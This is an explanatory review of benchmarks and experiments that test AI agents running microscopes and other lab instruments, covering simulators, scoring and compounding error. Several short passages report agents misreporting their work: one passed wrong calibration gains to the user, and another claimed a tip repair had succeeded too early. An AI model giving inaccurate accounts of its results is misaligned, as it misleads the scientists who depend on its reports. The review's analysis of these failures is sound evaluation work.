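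Claude was not much worse than GPT-4o at operating the microscope, scoring 85.3 percent against 88.3 on the documentation tasks, which consist mostly of instrument commands. Most of the points it lost were for sending work to the wrong agent, an error possible only in a harness that divides the work between agents.

The evidence does support the narrower claim that a high score on written questions is not enough to choose a model for a laboratory. To find out how well written scores predict laboratory scores, researchers would have to give both kinds of test to a larger set of models, in more than one harness. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) could supply the written test. It is a PhD-level benchmark of text and images on scanning probe microscopy, the family of techniques that includes atomic force microscopy.

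Even results from one set of laboratory tasks may be a poor guide to results on another. Johnson and Abshire collected 1,949 runs of 105 agent configurations on 53 tests, and trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it ranks a passing run above a failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. Its score was 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, mainly because it had learned which tests were hard, but only 0.55 for tests it had never seen. The predictions used little more than the choice of model, the number of agents and the retrieval settings, and a description of each task might have improved them. For now, a laboratory that wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job should test it on that job.

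### The calibration demonstration

Besides the benchmark, Mandal and colleagues present five demonstrations of work they say typically needs an expert. In the first, AILA calibrated the microscope by finding good values for the three gains.

A person loaded a sample with a known grid pattern. AILA's image optimiser then ran a genetic algorithm, a search method that tries a few candidate settings, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats. It used three candidates in each of 15 generations, which makes 45 images. According to the article, the algorithm rated each candidate by the structural similarity between the forward image *x* and the backward image *y*:

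$$SSIM(x,y)=l(x,y)^{\alpha}\,c(x,y)^{\beta}\,s(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

Here *l* compares the average brightness of the two images, *c* compares their contrast, and *s* is the ordinary correlation between them, apart from a small constant. The exponents set the weight of each part. A value of 1 means the images are identical.

In the first generation, similarity ranged from 0.392 to 0.768 and the images were visibly distorted. By the fifteenth, it was above 0.81, and the best gains (P 249, I 8,957, D 26) reached 0.818. The same gains gave a clean image of a larger area. The preprint's log ends with these gains too, but it records an error that fell from about 2,318 to 1,812 instead of a similarity, so the team may have calculated the similarity values separately. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of image quality, because a blunt tip can distort both passes in the same way.

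The user asked AILA to optimise the gains with a genetic algorithm and to leave the baseline uncorrected. GPT-4o's part was to choose the image optimiser, set its baseline option to "false" and report the result. According to the log, the run took four steps and about 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent scanning. A technician who started the same algorithm by hand would have got much the same gains. The same request is also question 35 of AFMBench, where the team classes it as basic.

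Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) argue for this division of work in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*. In their view, an ordinary algorithm performs a task with a defined numerical goal more reproducibly, and a language model "often adds only a superficial reasoning layer". They leave the model to decide what is worth measuring. Their system ran a microscope that applies a voltage through the tip and records how the material deforms. Its only instruction was to find out how the local structure of a ceramic affects the switching of its electric polarisation. The model defined which features of the first scan mattered, and a program chose the exact coordinates. After thirteen measurement sites, the model concluded that measurements in that area could not separate two of the possible influences. In repeated analyses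 of the same image, the model mostly named the same physical features but often wrote different code to locate them. This was a single experiment, but in it the model made choices that were already specified in the calibration request given to AILA.

AILA's other demonstrations were more demanding for GPT-4o. In the friction experiment, GPT-4o stepped through six setpoints, wrote the analysis and plotted the results in under six minutes. It also estimated the number of layers in a graphene flake and identified the type of tool that had dented a piece of glass.

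Unlike in the benchmark, the team chose the cases for the demonstrations and presents runs that worked, without repeated attempts or marks for each one. Marking could have caught a problem in the graphite demonstration, where AILA was to image steps one atomic layer high. According to the log, the optimiser returned gains of about 177, 8,338 and 0.007, but the agent told the user they were 208.51, 6,622.76 and 0.0114. The image still came out well, but anyone who copied the gains from the reply would have used the wrong ones.

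### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of AFMBench with current models. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (November 2026) still cites the original as the test of real atomic force microscopy. Current models would probably do far better on the basic tasks. Johnson and Abshire tested models ranging from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost every working configuration passed many of the single-action instrument tests, but most configurations failed several long workflows.

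The closest result with 2026 models comes from a scanning tunnelling microscope, a related instrument that also moves a fine tip over a surface but measures a tiny electric current instead of a force. Before using it, an operator often has to recondition the tip by touching it to the sample or applying a voltage pulse. Operators cannot predict whether a given pulse will sharpen or ruin the tip, and the work can take an expert hours.

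Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, first taught an agent the procedure while a human expert corrected it and the harness stored the lessons. They then damaged the tip on purpose and let the agent repair it without further messages. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the tip in 71 minutes. Claude Opus 5 restored another tip in 116 minutes, although the motor that moves the tip to new areas had jammed, as stated in the prompt. Claude's first voltage pulse made the tip worse, and its second sharpened it. An expert confirmed both models' results from the raw images. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini failed with the same prompt and the same jammed motor.

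This is much harder than anything in AFMBench, though both successes followed personal instruction. The agents had trouble with faults that nobody had told them about. When Cheng and colleagues secretly installed a bent tip, the agent announced success too early, and the operator rejected the claim. The agent then tried every procedure it had and stopped without working out that the tip was bent. The operator could not get a full image with that tip either.

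With a new, straight tip, the agent worked for 222 minutes and found only dirty surface. It suggested replacing the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a fresh area, and the agent finished in 29 minutes. The agent could not have turned the holder itself because the software had no command for it.

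## Testing models on simulated instruments

Testers simulate instruments because real ones are hard to reset or copy and easy to damage. Tests on real instruments can also take too long. Q-DevBench, the benchmark from Cai and colleagues, involved 1,850 runs. In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 71 minutes to repair a microscope tip. If each Q-DevBench run had lasted that long, one instrument would have been busy day and night for three months. The median Q-DevBench run took under ten minutes.

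Johnson and Abshire took a similar approach at Zeiss. Their simulator accepts the same Python commands as the company's X-ray microscopes, so they used it for large comparisons of agents and did the final checks on a real microscope.

The drawback of simulation is that an agent encounters only the parts of a laboratory that the designers included. Q-DevBench gives agents real measurements and lets them write code, but it has no control screens. *LabOSBench* copies the control screens but requires very little interpretation of data.

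### An instrument made from a data file

Q-DevBench's 37 tasks come from working physicists. Eighteen are about current flow through quantum materials, 17 about scanning-probe images, and two about calibration or choosing between physical models. For each task, an experimentalist supplied a written request, a file of measurements, a description of the file's columns and a rubric for awarding 0 to 4 points.

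The team then turned each file into a virtual instrument that accepts a real instrument's commands. A language model helped to write the code. The code sorts the columns into settings, such as the position of a tip or the strength of a magnetic field, and readings, such as a height or a voltage. If the agent asks for a reading at a setting that is in the file, it gets the recorded value. Between recorded settings, the code interpolates, which means that it estimates the reading from its neighbours. With readings *y₀* and *y₁* at the settings *x₀* and *x₁*, linear interpolation gives

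$$y(x)=y_0+\frac{x-x_0}{x_1-x_0}\,(y_1-y_0)$$

Suppose the file lists a height of 2.0 nanometres at position 10 and 2.4 nanometres at position 20. An agent that measures at position 15 gets 2.2 nanometres.

This works as long as no important features lie between the recorded points. If the original experiment skipped over a narrow peak, no agent can find it, however finely it scans. Only two of the instruments have built-in noise. The others return the same number every time, so averaging fifty readings, as a physicist might do with a noisy amplifier, gives no more information than taking one.

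The team checked the simulated instruments by comparing their output with the original files. For 35 of the 37 tasks, the typical error was below 1 percent of the range of the measured values. The other two had errors of 2.4 percent, for a very large microscope map, and 11 percent, on one channel of the only instrument that uses a formula instead of recorded data. Most of the checks used the recorded settings, where interpolation automatically returns the recorded value, as Cai and colleagues point out. The checks therefore show that the code reads the files correctly, but not how closely interpolated readings match what the real device would have produced.

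Twenty of the tasks use publicly released datasets. The team chose data that models were unlikely to have seen in training, but a model might still know the published finding and work towards it.

### Counting atomic steps

In an imaging task closely related to the roughness request, the agent has to take an atomic force microscope image of a chromium oxide crystal, find the atomic steps, count the terraces and measure the height of a step. The surface of such a crystal resembles a very shallow staircase, with flat terraces separated by steps less than a nanometre high.

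Every run starts with the same instruction file. Under its rules, the agent must not use shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) or invent data. It must check units and limits before changing a setting, and measure again if the results are inconclusive. The agent chooses the area to scan and the number of points, then runs the scan through InstrMCP. If it takes too few points, neighbouring edges may merge in the scan.

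The agent then has to find the terraces in a grid of heights. If the image is tilted, each terrace slopes and its heights overlap with those of the next, so the agent has to subtract the slope first. It can then plot the heights along a line across the staircase, or count how often each height occurs, which gives a peak for each terrace. The expected answer is nine terraces and eight edges, each edge about 0.454 nanometres high.

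That height is twice the spacing between planes of oxygen atoms in the crystal, which is about 0.227 nanometres. An agent that reported this spacing from memory as the step height would be wrong by a factor of two, even if its scan was perfect. Another easy mistake is to count the eight edges and report eight terraces. The grading gives more weight to a correct and consistent procedure than to agreement with a fixed answer, so a sound analysis with one error can still earn most of the points.

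This task requires less microscopy than the AFMBench tasks, because the agent never has to lower a tip or adjust the feedback gains. But it involves more analysis. The agent has to work out how to find a terrace, whereas in AFMBench a ready-made tool calculated the roughness.

### High marks for measuring, low marks for analysing

The average score over all runs was 1.89 out of 4, where 2 means partial credit with significant gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 2.22, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 1.52. Most of the configurations in between scored too close together to rank. Raising the reasoning effort for two of the OpenAI models increased the score by only about 0.1 points, which could be chance.

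The team then divided the rubric criteria into two groups. Measurement criteria cover finding the instruments, setting up the scan, collecting data, running code and making basic plots. Analysis criteria cover extracting quantities, choosing formulas and reasoning about the physics. In the chromium oxide task, getting a usable image would fall under measurement, and getting the right step height from it would fall under analysis. Each of the ten configurations met 70 to 83 percent of the measurement criteria but only 28 to 46 percent of the analysis criteria.

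Cai and colleagues also used keywords to sort the missing rubric elements by cause. Mistakes in operating instruments account for only about 1.5 percent of them, and mistakes in quantitative analysis for about 36 percent.

The 1.5 percent figure doesn't show that agents have mastered laboratory instruments. About three quarters of the criteria concern analysis, so analysis would account for most of the lost marks even if agents were equally good at analysis and measurement. Agents also missed 17 to 30 percent of the measurement criteria, or roughly a tenth of all the criteria they missed. Most of those measurement misses must therefore fall under other categories, such as problems with data collection, code or plots.

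Some operating mistakes are also impossible on a virtual instrument. On real equipment, an agent that changes a magnetic field too quickly can record the sample before it has settled. A virtual instrument returns the stored reading at any speed, so the same careless code would count as correct. The 1.5 percent is best understood as the rate of plain errors, such as wrong commands, when InstrMCP also supplied code templates and reminders to wait.

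### Giving agents the data

The agents may analyse badly because they don't know enough physics, or because a long measuring session leaves them with a lot of text to keep track of and perhaps with poor data. To find out which, the team repeated all 37 tasks with nine of the ten configurations, giving them the complete reference data as files so that they only had to analyse it.

Every configuration improved, and the share of analysis criteria met rose by an average of 26 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46 to 79 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex from 44 to 81 percent. According to the team, this closed about two thirds of the gap between the measurement and analysis scores. They conclude that much of the gap comes from the burden of the measuring session and the rest from a real weakness in scientific reasoning.

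The trouble with this reading is that several things changed at once:

| | Full test | Analysis-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever the agent measured | Complete reference files |
| Tools | InstrMCP and a notebook, no shell commands | The agent's usual file and shell tools |
| Request | Measure and analyse | Analyse only |
| Grading | Judge sees another model's review of the code | No code review, and a different prompt for the judge |

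The reference files remove noise and gaps, but they also show which range the original physicist thought worth measuring, and how finely. Choosing the range and resolution is part of scientific reasoning, so some of the improvement that the team attributes to a lighter session may come from having that choice already made for the agent, which would have got it wrong.

The tools are another possible explanation. The agents in Q-DevBench are commercial programming assistants, built to open files and run shell commands. The full test forbade shell commands and blocked direct access to the data files, while the analysis-only test allowed both. This could help an agent even if its knowledge of physics and ability to cope with long sessions stayed the same.

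The change in grading may also matter. In the full test, the judge read a technical review in which another model described what the agent's code did. Without that review, a judge may overlook a coding mistake and award the mark. The team's comparison with a second judge doesn't show whether this happens, because both judges read the same reviews.

Some of this would be easy to check. The team could regrade the saved runs from the full test with the analysis-only prompt and no code review, which needs no new runs by the agents. It could also start a fresh session in which each agent analyses the data it had already collected. The problem would be the long session if the scores rose, and the data if they stayed low.

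Grading alone is unlikely to explain an improvement this large in all nine configurations, so the measuring session or the data probably limits agents' performance, though how much each contributes is unknown. Even with a clean, complete dataset and familiar tools, the best agents missed about a fifth of the analysis criteria.

### Tasks that a model wrote

Writing a task by hand takes an expert's time, so the team also built a pipeline that generates tasks from published papers. People choose the papers, and a language model summarises each one, picks a question, selects a portion of the data that can answer it, and writes the request, the reference answer and the rubric. An expert reviewed the resulting 47 tasks.

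The generated tasks proved much easier. The nine configurations that tried both sets averaged 1.88 on the experts' tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that the generated tasks ask narrower questions and need fewer judgements in sequence. The models may also have been familiar with the material, since all 47 tasks come from published papers. A rubric written by a model may also favour the kind of answer that models give.

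The difference of 1.19 points is larger than the 0.70 points between the best and worst configurations on the experts' tasks. The score thus depended more on who wrote the tasks than on which agent did them, so a laboratory has little reason to rely on an average score unless it knows where the tasks came from.

The models in Q-DevBench are no longer current either. The tip-repair experiments, which involved three of the same researchers, used two newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Newer models would probably score higher, but the published results don't show whether they would improve more on measurement or on analysis.

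### Imitation control screens

*LabOSBench* simulates the control screens of eight instruments in a web browser: three kinds of microscope, a scanning probe instrument, an X-ray diffractometer, an X-ray spectrometer, a focused ion beam for cutting samples and an atom probe. Each workflow has 8 to 20 subtasks, and there are 96 subtasks in total. For the diffractometer, the agent has to select a specimen, load it through the chamber doors, power up the instrument, set the angles, step size and scan rate, run the scan and save the result.

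A script inside the page records whether the simulator has reached the required state. In the main test, the team put each simulator in the correct starting state for one subtask, gave the agent up to 50 actions and ran every subtask twice. An instrument's score is the average success rate of its subtasks, so clicking "save" counts as much as aligning a laser.

The best system, GPT-5.5 inside the GTA1 framework, averaged 0.814, compared with 0.924 for humans. The two were close on the electron microscopes and furthest apart on the light microscope, where GTA1 scored 0.71 and humans 0.92. GTA1 completed 94 percent of the subtasks for preparing samples, but only 64 percent of those for switching on and aligning the instrument.

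There were five subtasks that none of the 12 systems ever completed. Two of them, centring a laser spot on a light detector and bringing the edge of a diaphragm into focus, require the agent to make an adjustment, look at the effect and adjust again. Two others involved positioning the stage of the ion beam instrument. Humans also fell short of a perfect score on five of the eight instruments, so some subtasks may be awkward for anybody or have unusually strict checks.

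### Focusing the electron microscope

For most subtasks, it is enough to check whether the agent pressed the right button or chose an acceptable value. Focusing is different, because an agent can move the focus slider and leave the picture blurred. The team therefore compared the pictures from the scanning electron microscope with a reference picture, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$PSNR=10\log_{10}\frac{MAX^2}{MSE}$$

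*MSE* is the average squared difference in brightness between matching pixels, and *MAX* is the highest possible brightness. On a scale from 0 to 255, a typical difference of 25 gives about 20 decibels and one of 2.5 gives about 40, so a higher decibel value means a closer match.

GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate at focusing and produced the best picture. The picture score is useful because eight of the 12 systems passed the ordinary focusing subtask in both runs, and a pass doesn't show how sharp the picture was. But the score requires a reference picture, which someone examining a new sample doesn't have. It can also be low for a sharp picture of a slightly different spot.

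GPT-5.5 focused the scanning electron microscope well but failed all ten attempts to operate it from start to finish.

### From single steps to a whole workflow

It is tempting to estimate success on a workflow from success on its steps. If each of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and no step affects another, the chance of completing them all is *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. GTA1 scored 0.875 on the scanning electron microscope, which has 12 subtasks:

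$$P=p^N=0.875^{12}\approx 0.20$$

By this estimate, an agent that gets seven out of eight steps right would complete one workflow in five. To complete nine workflows in ten, it would need to get about 99.1 percent of steps right.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p* multiplied by itself *H* times equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

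$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and at 99.9 percent that rises to about 693. An improvement that hardly shows in a test of single steps can therefore make a big difference in a long experiment.

The estimate of 0.20 for the electron microscope is nevertheless too high, because it applies the average success rate of 0.875 to every subtask. GTA1 completed ten of the subtasks in both runs and selected the sample in one run out of two. It never completed the last subtask, which was to find, centre and save a particular region of a larger picture. Multiplying the separate rates gives zero. If steps are independent, unequal success rates have a smaller product than equal rates with the same average, so 0.20 is the most that independent steps could give here.

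The steps may not be independent, though. If everything works in 87.5 percent of runs and everything fails in the rest, each step succeeds 87.5 percent of the time, and so does the whole workflow. If every run instead contains at least one failure, at a step that varies from run to run, the workflow never succeeds. For 12 steps with a success rate of 0.875 each, the workflow's success rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.875.

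The team measured complete workflows only with GPT-5.5 on its own, not with GTA1. It ran each of them ten times. The table compares the results with the highest rate that independent steps could give:

| Instrument | Subtasks | Average subtask score | Highest rate if independent | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray spectrometer | 8 | 1.00 | 100% | 70% |
| Atom probe | 12 | 0.92 | 35% | 80% |
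| X-ray diffractometer | 8 | 0.63 | 2% | 60% |
| Scanning electron microscope | 12 | 0.83 | 11% | 0% |
| Scanning probe microscope | 14 | 0.79 | 3% | 0% |
| Transmission electron microscope | 10 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Light microscope | 12 | 0.50 | Below 0.1% | 0% |
| Focused ion beam | 20 | 0.65 | Below 0.1% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **0.73** | **19%** | **26%** |

*LabOSBench* cites severe error accumulation as the reason for the drop from 73 to 26 percent. But if errors were independent, multiplying the subtask success rates would give 19 percent or less. The results therefore show no sign that early errors make later ones more likely, although the estimates are rough because each subtask was run only twice.

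The spectrometer results show how rough these figures are. GPT-5.5 passed all 16 single-subtask runs but failed three of the ten complete workflows. Both results are compatible with a true success rate of about 96 percent per step, at which the model would complete 70 percent of the workflows and have about an even chance of passing all 16 single-subtask runs.

The diffractometer results are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 failed three of the eight subtasks in both runs when each was tested separately, yet it completed the whole workflow in six of ten runs. If it could do each of those three subtasks 60 percent of the time, the chance of failing all six separate runs would be about 0.4 percent. Starting in the middle of a procedure may confuse agents, but that wouldn't explain the failures at selecting the specimen, which is the first step of the workflow. The instructions or checks may also have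 differed between the two kinds of test. Scores on isolated subtasks can therefore underestimate an agent's ability as well as overestimate it.

Other work suggests that errors do affect later steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up a number for each word and adding it to a running total. They then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, so the problem may matter less for current agents.

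An agent can also notice and correct an error, which raises the success rate above the simple estimate. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this could help over 100 steps. In their invented example, the agent makes an error at 3 percent of steps, and an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance per step of causing failure. Without correction, about one run in ten avoids failure. If the agent has a 25 percent chance per step of correcting the error, about six in ten do.

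Agents often miss the chance to correct an error. Wang and colleagues had Claude examine 95 failed runs of software agents, none of them in a laboratory. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It is reasonable to treat the figure of 0.20 the same way.

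### Drift and hysteresis

Because the virtual instruments in Q-DevBench don't drift, an agent can measure the left half of an image, analyse it for an hour, then measure the right half, and the two halves will line up perfectly. On a real microscope, the sample may have moved under the tip during that hour.

The simulator also leaves out hysteresis and interference between channels. A magnetic material with hysteresis may give different readings at the same field depending on whether the field is rising or falling. If the virtual instrument looks up its readings by field alone, it can't reproduce this. An agent that doesn't approach every measurement from the same direction would then get the right answer in the simulator but could get a wrong one in the laboratory.

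Designers can add such effects. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) combines real images and measurements with simulated drift, blur and penalties for each action. But designers have to guess how the instrument behaves. In one version, scanning a larger area takes more time, while in another it takes the same time but gives a blurrier image. When the researchers retrained their control policies (rules for choosing the next action) under the second assumption, some results improved and others got worse. They recommend measuring the trade-off between speed and image quality on a particular microscope before choosing a policy for it.

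### Waiting time and cost

Q-DevBench doesn't penalize agents for the time a measurement would take, so they can always choose a slow, fine sweep. A physicist with two days on a shared magnet would have to decide whether a fast, coarse sweep is good enough. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't reward agents for choosing measurements that yield more information per hour.

*EmbodiedLab* (2026) is stricter and counts all simulated time toward a limit. The limit is between 200 and 1,500 seconds for tasks whose answer is a physical quantity.

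*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) makes waiting the main difficulty. The agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. Each crop occupies a compartment for 180 days unless the agent destroys it. At the end, the agent recommends one set of growing conditions, and the software calculates the profit those conditions would bring in weather the agent has not seen.

Three low-cost models tried this on 48 simulated sites. Their recommendations earned 28.02 to 29.62 euros per square metre. A standard setting that growers use earned 29.34 without any experiments, so the models' year of experiments brought little or no gain. A conventional optimisation program earned 33.62. However, it started from the growers' setting, which the models did not have, and Ding and Feng had tuned the program on other sites.

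The models' use of the year is more informative than the gap in profit. They planted all the compartments together, in two successive batches, so nothing they measured while a crop was growing could influence what they planted next. This habit would have gone unnoticed in a simulator with instant results. It may not have reduced their profit much, however, because readings during the season did not improve the optimisation program's results either.

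### Damage and hidden faults

Nothing breaks in these simulators, and Q-DevBench also excludes the riskiest operations, such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, the vessel that keeps a sample close to absolute zero. Its runs therefore can't show whether an agent would be careful with very expensive equipment.

Replayed data also gives the same result for the same action, which real instruments don't always do. In the tip repair by Claude Opus 5, a pulse of 5 volts for one millisecond spoiled the tip, and an identical pulse sharpened it. The results differed because of the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip, which no one could see. A virtual instrument could draw the outcome at random, but someone would first have to find out how often each one occurs.

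Faults that nobody expects are harder still to simulate. When the motor that moves the tip first jammed in that laboratory, Cheng and colleagues did not tell the agent. The agent guessed that the tip had travelled off the crystal and onto the glue around it, and commanded longer moves. Later, it worked out that it could not infer how far the motor had moved from the number of steps it had commanded. The operator then explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage. The agent commanded another 6,000 steps and the tip moved about 6.5 nanometres, though the agent did eventually produce a usable tip. In a typical simulator, a command for 6,000 steps moves the tip by 6,000 steps, so an agent has no reason to check how far the tip has moved.

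### Comparing a simulator with the real instrument

The most direct way to find out whether these omissions matter is to run the same agent on both the simulated and the physical instrument. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a setup that makes this possible, using an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. The researchers measured every well of a plate in advance. In the simulated version, the agent chooses a well and receives its recorded file, while the tools, quality checks and submission rules stay the same as on the physical instrument. Since a file exists for every choice, the simulator never has to interpolate, and the researchers know which well was best. This approach requires a limited number of choices, so it would not work for a magnet that can be set to any field in its range.

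Other simulators have been checked less thoroughly. dos Reis and Dravid describe the output of their simulated microscope as physically plausible but not calibrated. Johnson and Abshire tested selected agents on a real X-ray microscope, using tasks with known answers. For example, the agent had to measure a 29-millimetre-wide plastic block to within a millimetre or two and count its five pores larger than one millimetre. In successful runs, it completed the whole procedure. But their records combine runs on the simulator with runs on several microscope models, and the software changed during the study, so they don't provide a clean comparison between the simulator and real microscopes.

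Cai and colleagues leave tests on live hardware to future work, so it is not yet known whether an agent that meets 83 percent of the measurement criteria on Q-DevBench's virtual instruments would do as well on the physical instruments that supplied the data.

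## Testing how models read results and choose the next experiment

A laboratory that can neither spare an instrument nor build a virtual one can still use its old files to test a model. The files can test how well the model works out what a result shows and how far to trust it, and how well it chooses the next experiment. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure judgement in AI research, also separates result analysis from experimental design.

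In the roughness task, an agent that reads the image well notices that most of the 1.73 nanometres comes from tilt. It then must choose between subtracting the slope, levelling the sample for a new scan, and scanning a second spot in case the first was unusual. An agent could spot the tilt and still waste an hour on a new scan when subtraction would have been enough.

### What old records can test

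To build such a test, a tester picks a moment in a past project and collects the information the laboratory had then, such as images, instrument files and notes. The tester removes everything the scientists later concluded or did.

Later work often shows whether an agent read a result correctly. If a gel suggests that the third colony of bacteria carries the right gene, sequencing the colony's DNA shows whether it does. The agent's choice of the next experiment is harder to grade because the archive contains only the results of experiments the laboratory ran. If the agent chooses a different one, graders can't look up how it would have turned out. The builders of the simulated mass-spectrometry instrument avoided this problem by measuring every well beforehand, but few projects leave such complete records.

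### Gels, plates and other raw results

BioBasicsBench, a 100-task benchmark that OpenAI published in November 2026, tests how well agents read experimental results. OpenAI was concerned that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than everyday results. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI worked with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, to take the tasks from real experiments. The agent has to interpret gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images or instrument readings, find errors, and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

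The score is the average share of the available points that an agent earns. At a setting that allows extra reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8 percent. That is a large improvement, but an average like this is a poor measure of reliability.

One task Astra failed involved colony PCR, which biologists use to find out which bacterial colonies on a plate have taken up a new piece of DNA. They copy a stretch of DNA from each colony and run the copies through a gel, which sorts them by length, so colonies with and without the new piece show bands in different places. Astra correctly saw that the bands formed two patterns, but it mixed up what they meant and picked the wrong colony. Sharper vision would not have helped, because telling which pattern is which requires working out the expected lengths or comparing the bands with a sample of known DNA.

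In a counting task, Astra missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12 percent too high. The total understates the error because misses and false counts offset each other. If the plate had 100 colonies and Astra missed ten, it must have counted about 22 that were not there.

The counting error would often do less harm than choosing the wrong colony. Biologists usually count colonies to estimate how many bacteria a liquid contained, and a count of 100 varies by about 10 percent through chance alone. A wrong colony can waste days of work, because a biologist may grow it and use it in further experiments before discovering the mistake. According to DeepTech, OpenAI warns that the higher score does not mean the models can make dependable judgements in a laboratory, and lists reading images, checking controls and using the experimental context as areas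 to improve.

Astra scores higher when the evidence is already in data files. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) lists it at 79.26 percent on a set of bioinformatics investigations, just behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 81.11 percent. But the questions and grading are also different, so the comparison can't show that images are the problem.

A comparison within one benchmark is more useful. LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, has 750 tasks by 173 scientists, and a little over half of them come with images, tables or other files. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 45.1 percent of the text-only tasks and 28.1 percent of the tasks with files. Each group has at least 350 tasks, so the gap of 17 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the tasks with files may also be harder for other reasons, such as needing longer calculations.

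The pass rate also mixes reading results with choosing what to do next. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe a task that uses gene-activity data from a slice of a cervical tumour. The model has to sort the measured spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two treatments that target a protein on the tumour cells. Of the rubric's 76 points, 51 are for describing the tissue and the possible targets, and 25 are for the treatment recommendation. A response needs 70 percent of the points to pass, so one that described everything correctly but recommended no treatment would narrowly fail with 67 percent.

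Results by type of work suggest that design is a weak point. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* lists a pass rate of 57.7 percent for "translation" (connecting laboratory findings to patients) and 30.7 percent for design and optimisation. LabCritics also notes that OpenAI built the test, ran it and used it to promote its own model, but OpenAI had 453 outside experts review the tasks, and nearly all of them agreed that they resembled real work. The scores are already somewhat dated, since in October OpenAI published a system card for a successor model, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

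Models get only one reply in LifeSciBench, so they cannot ask for a missing control or a clearer image. A scientist would often ask for these when a gel is ambiguous.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to separate reading a figure from finding it. It tests models on each of 101 figures under three conditions: with the image, with the full paper, and with neither, so that the model has to find the paper itself. A model that answers correctly from the image but not from the paper can read the figure but has trouble locating it. The protocol tasks have unusually clear answers because an expert plants the error, altering one step, for example by changing a temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model then receives the bad result and has to name the error.

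Across the roughly 1,900 tasks, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the predecessor, LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, including open answers in place of multiple choice. (Despite the similar names, Gamow Labs' LabBench is a separate test.)

### Choosing from the record

LabBench is the most direct test of choosing the next experiment from old records. Gamow Labs built it from 20 past laboratory decisions. Reilly and colleagues ran five agents once on each task, using each model vendor's own harness. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, though Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35 minutes. Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 18 and 30 percent.

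In one drug-response task, the records describe four compounds that kill cells. Fifteen minutes after treatment, one has activated the genes controlled by NF-κB, a protein complex involved in stress responses, far more strongly than the others. The records don't show whether this activity causes the cells to die or merely accompanies their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but all ranked it second, while the laboratory's answer ranked it first.

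The team also sorted the 406 criteria by what they require:

| What the criterion requires | Share passed, all agents | Share that no agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Quantify or read out | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

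Reilly and colleagues conclude that agents "excel" at interpreting earlier experiments but not at choosing the next one. Agents did score lowest on choosing, but "excel" overstates how well they interpreted results. They failed more than half of even the identification criteria and passed only 30 percent of the criteria about quantities, nine percentage points more than for choosing. In Q-DevBench, too, agents lost far more marks on analysing data than on measuring.

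The tasks also involve fewer choices of experiment than the benchmark's description suggests. The team divides them into analysis, review and design tasks, with 261, 84 and 61 criteria respectively. At 20 to 22 criteria per task, that makes thirteen analysis tasks, four reviews and three design tasks. A separate group of 23 criteria covers the core decision in each task, which can be a conclusion about data as well as a choice of experiment. Astra passed 52 percent of these, but only 3 percent of the 70 criteria about experiment design, where Opus did best with 9 percent. Astra therefore often reached the laboratory's main decision without specifying an experiment the way the laboratory had.

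### Criteria that every agent failed

No agent passed 182 of the 406 criteria. This is far more than separate, unrelated mistakes would produce. If each agent failed at its own average rate, and one agent's failures had nothing to do with another's, the chance of all five failing a criterion would be

$$0.592\times0.595\times0.704\times0.718\times0.816\approx 0.145$$

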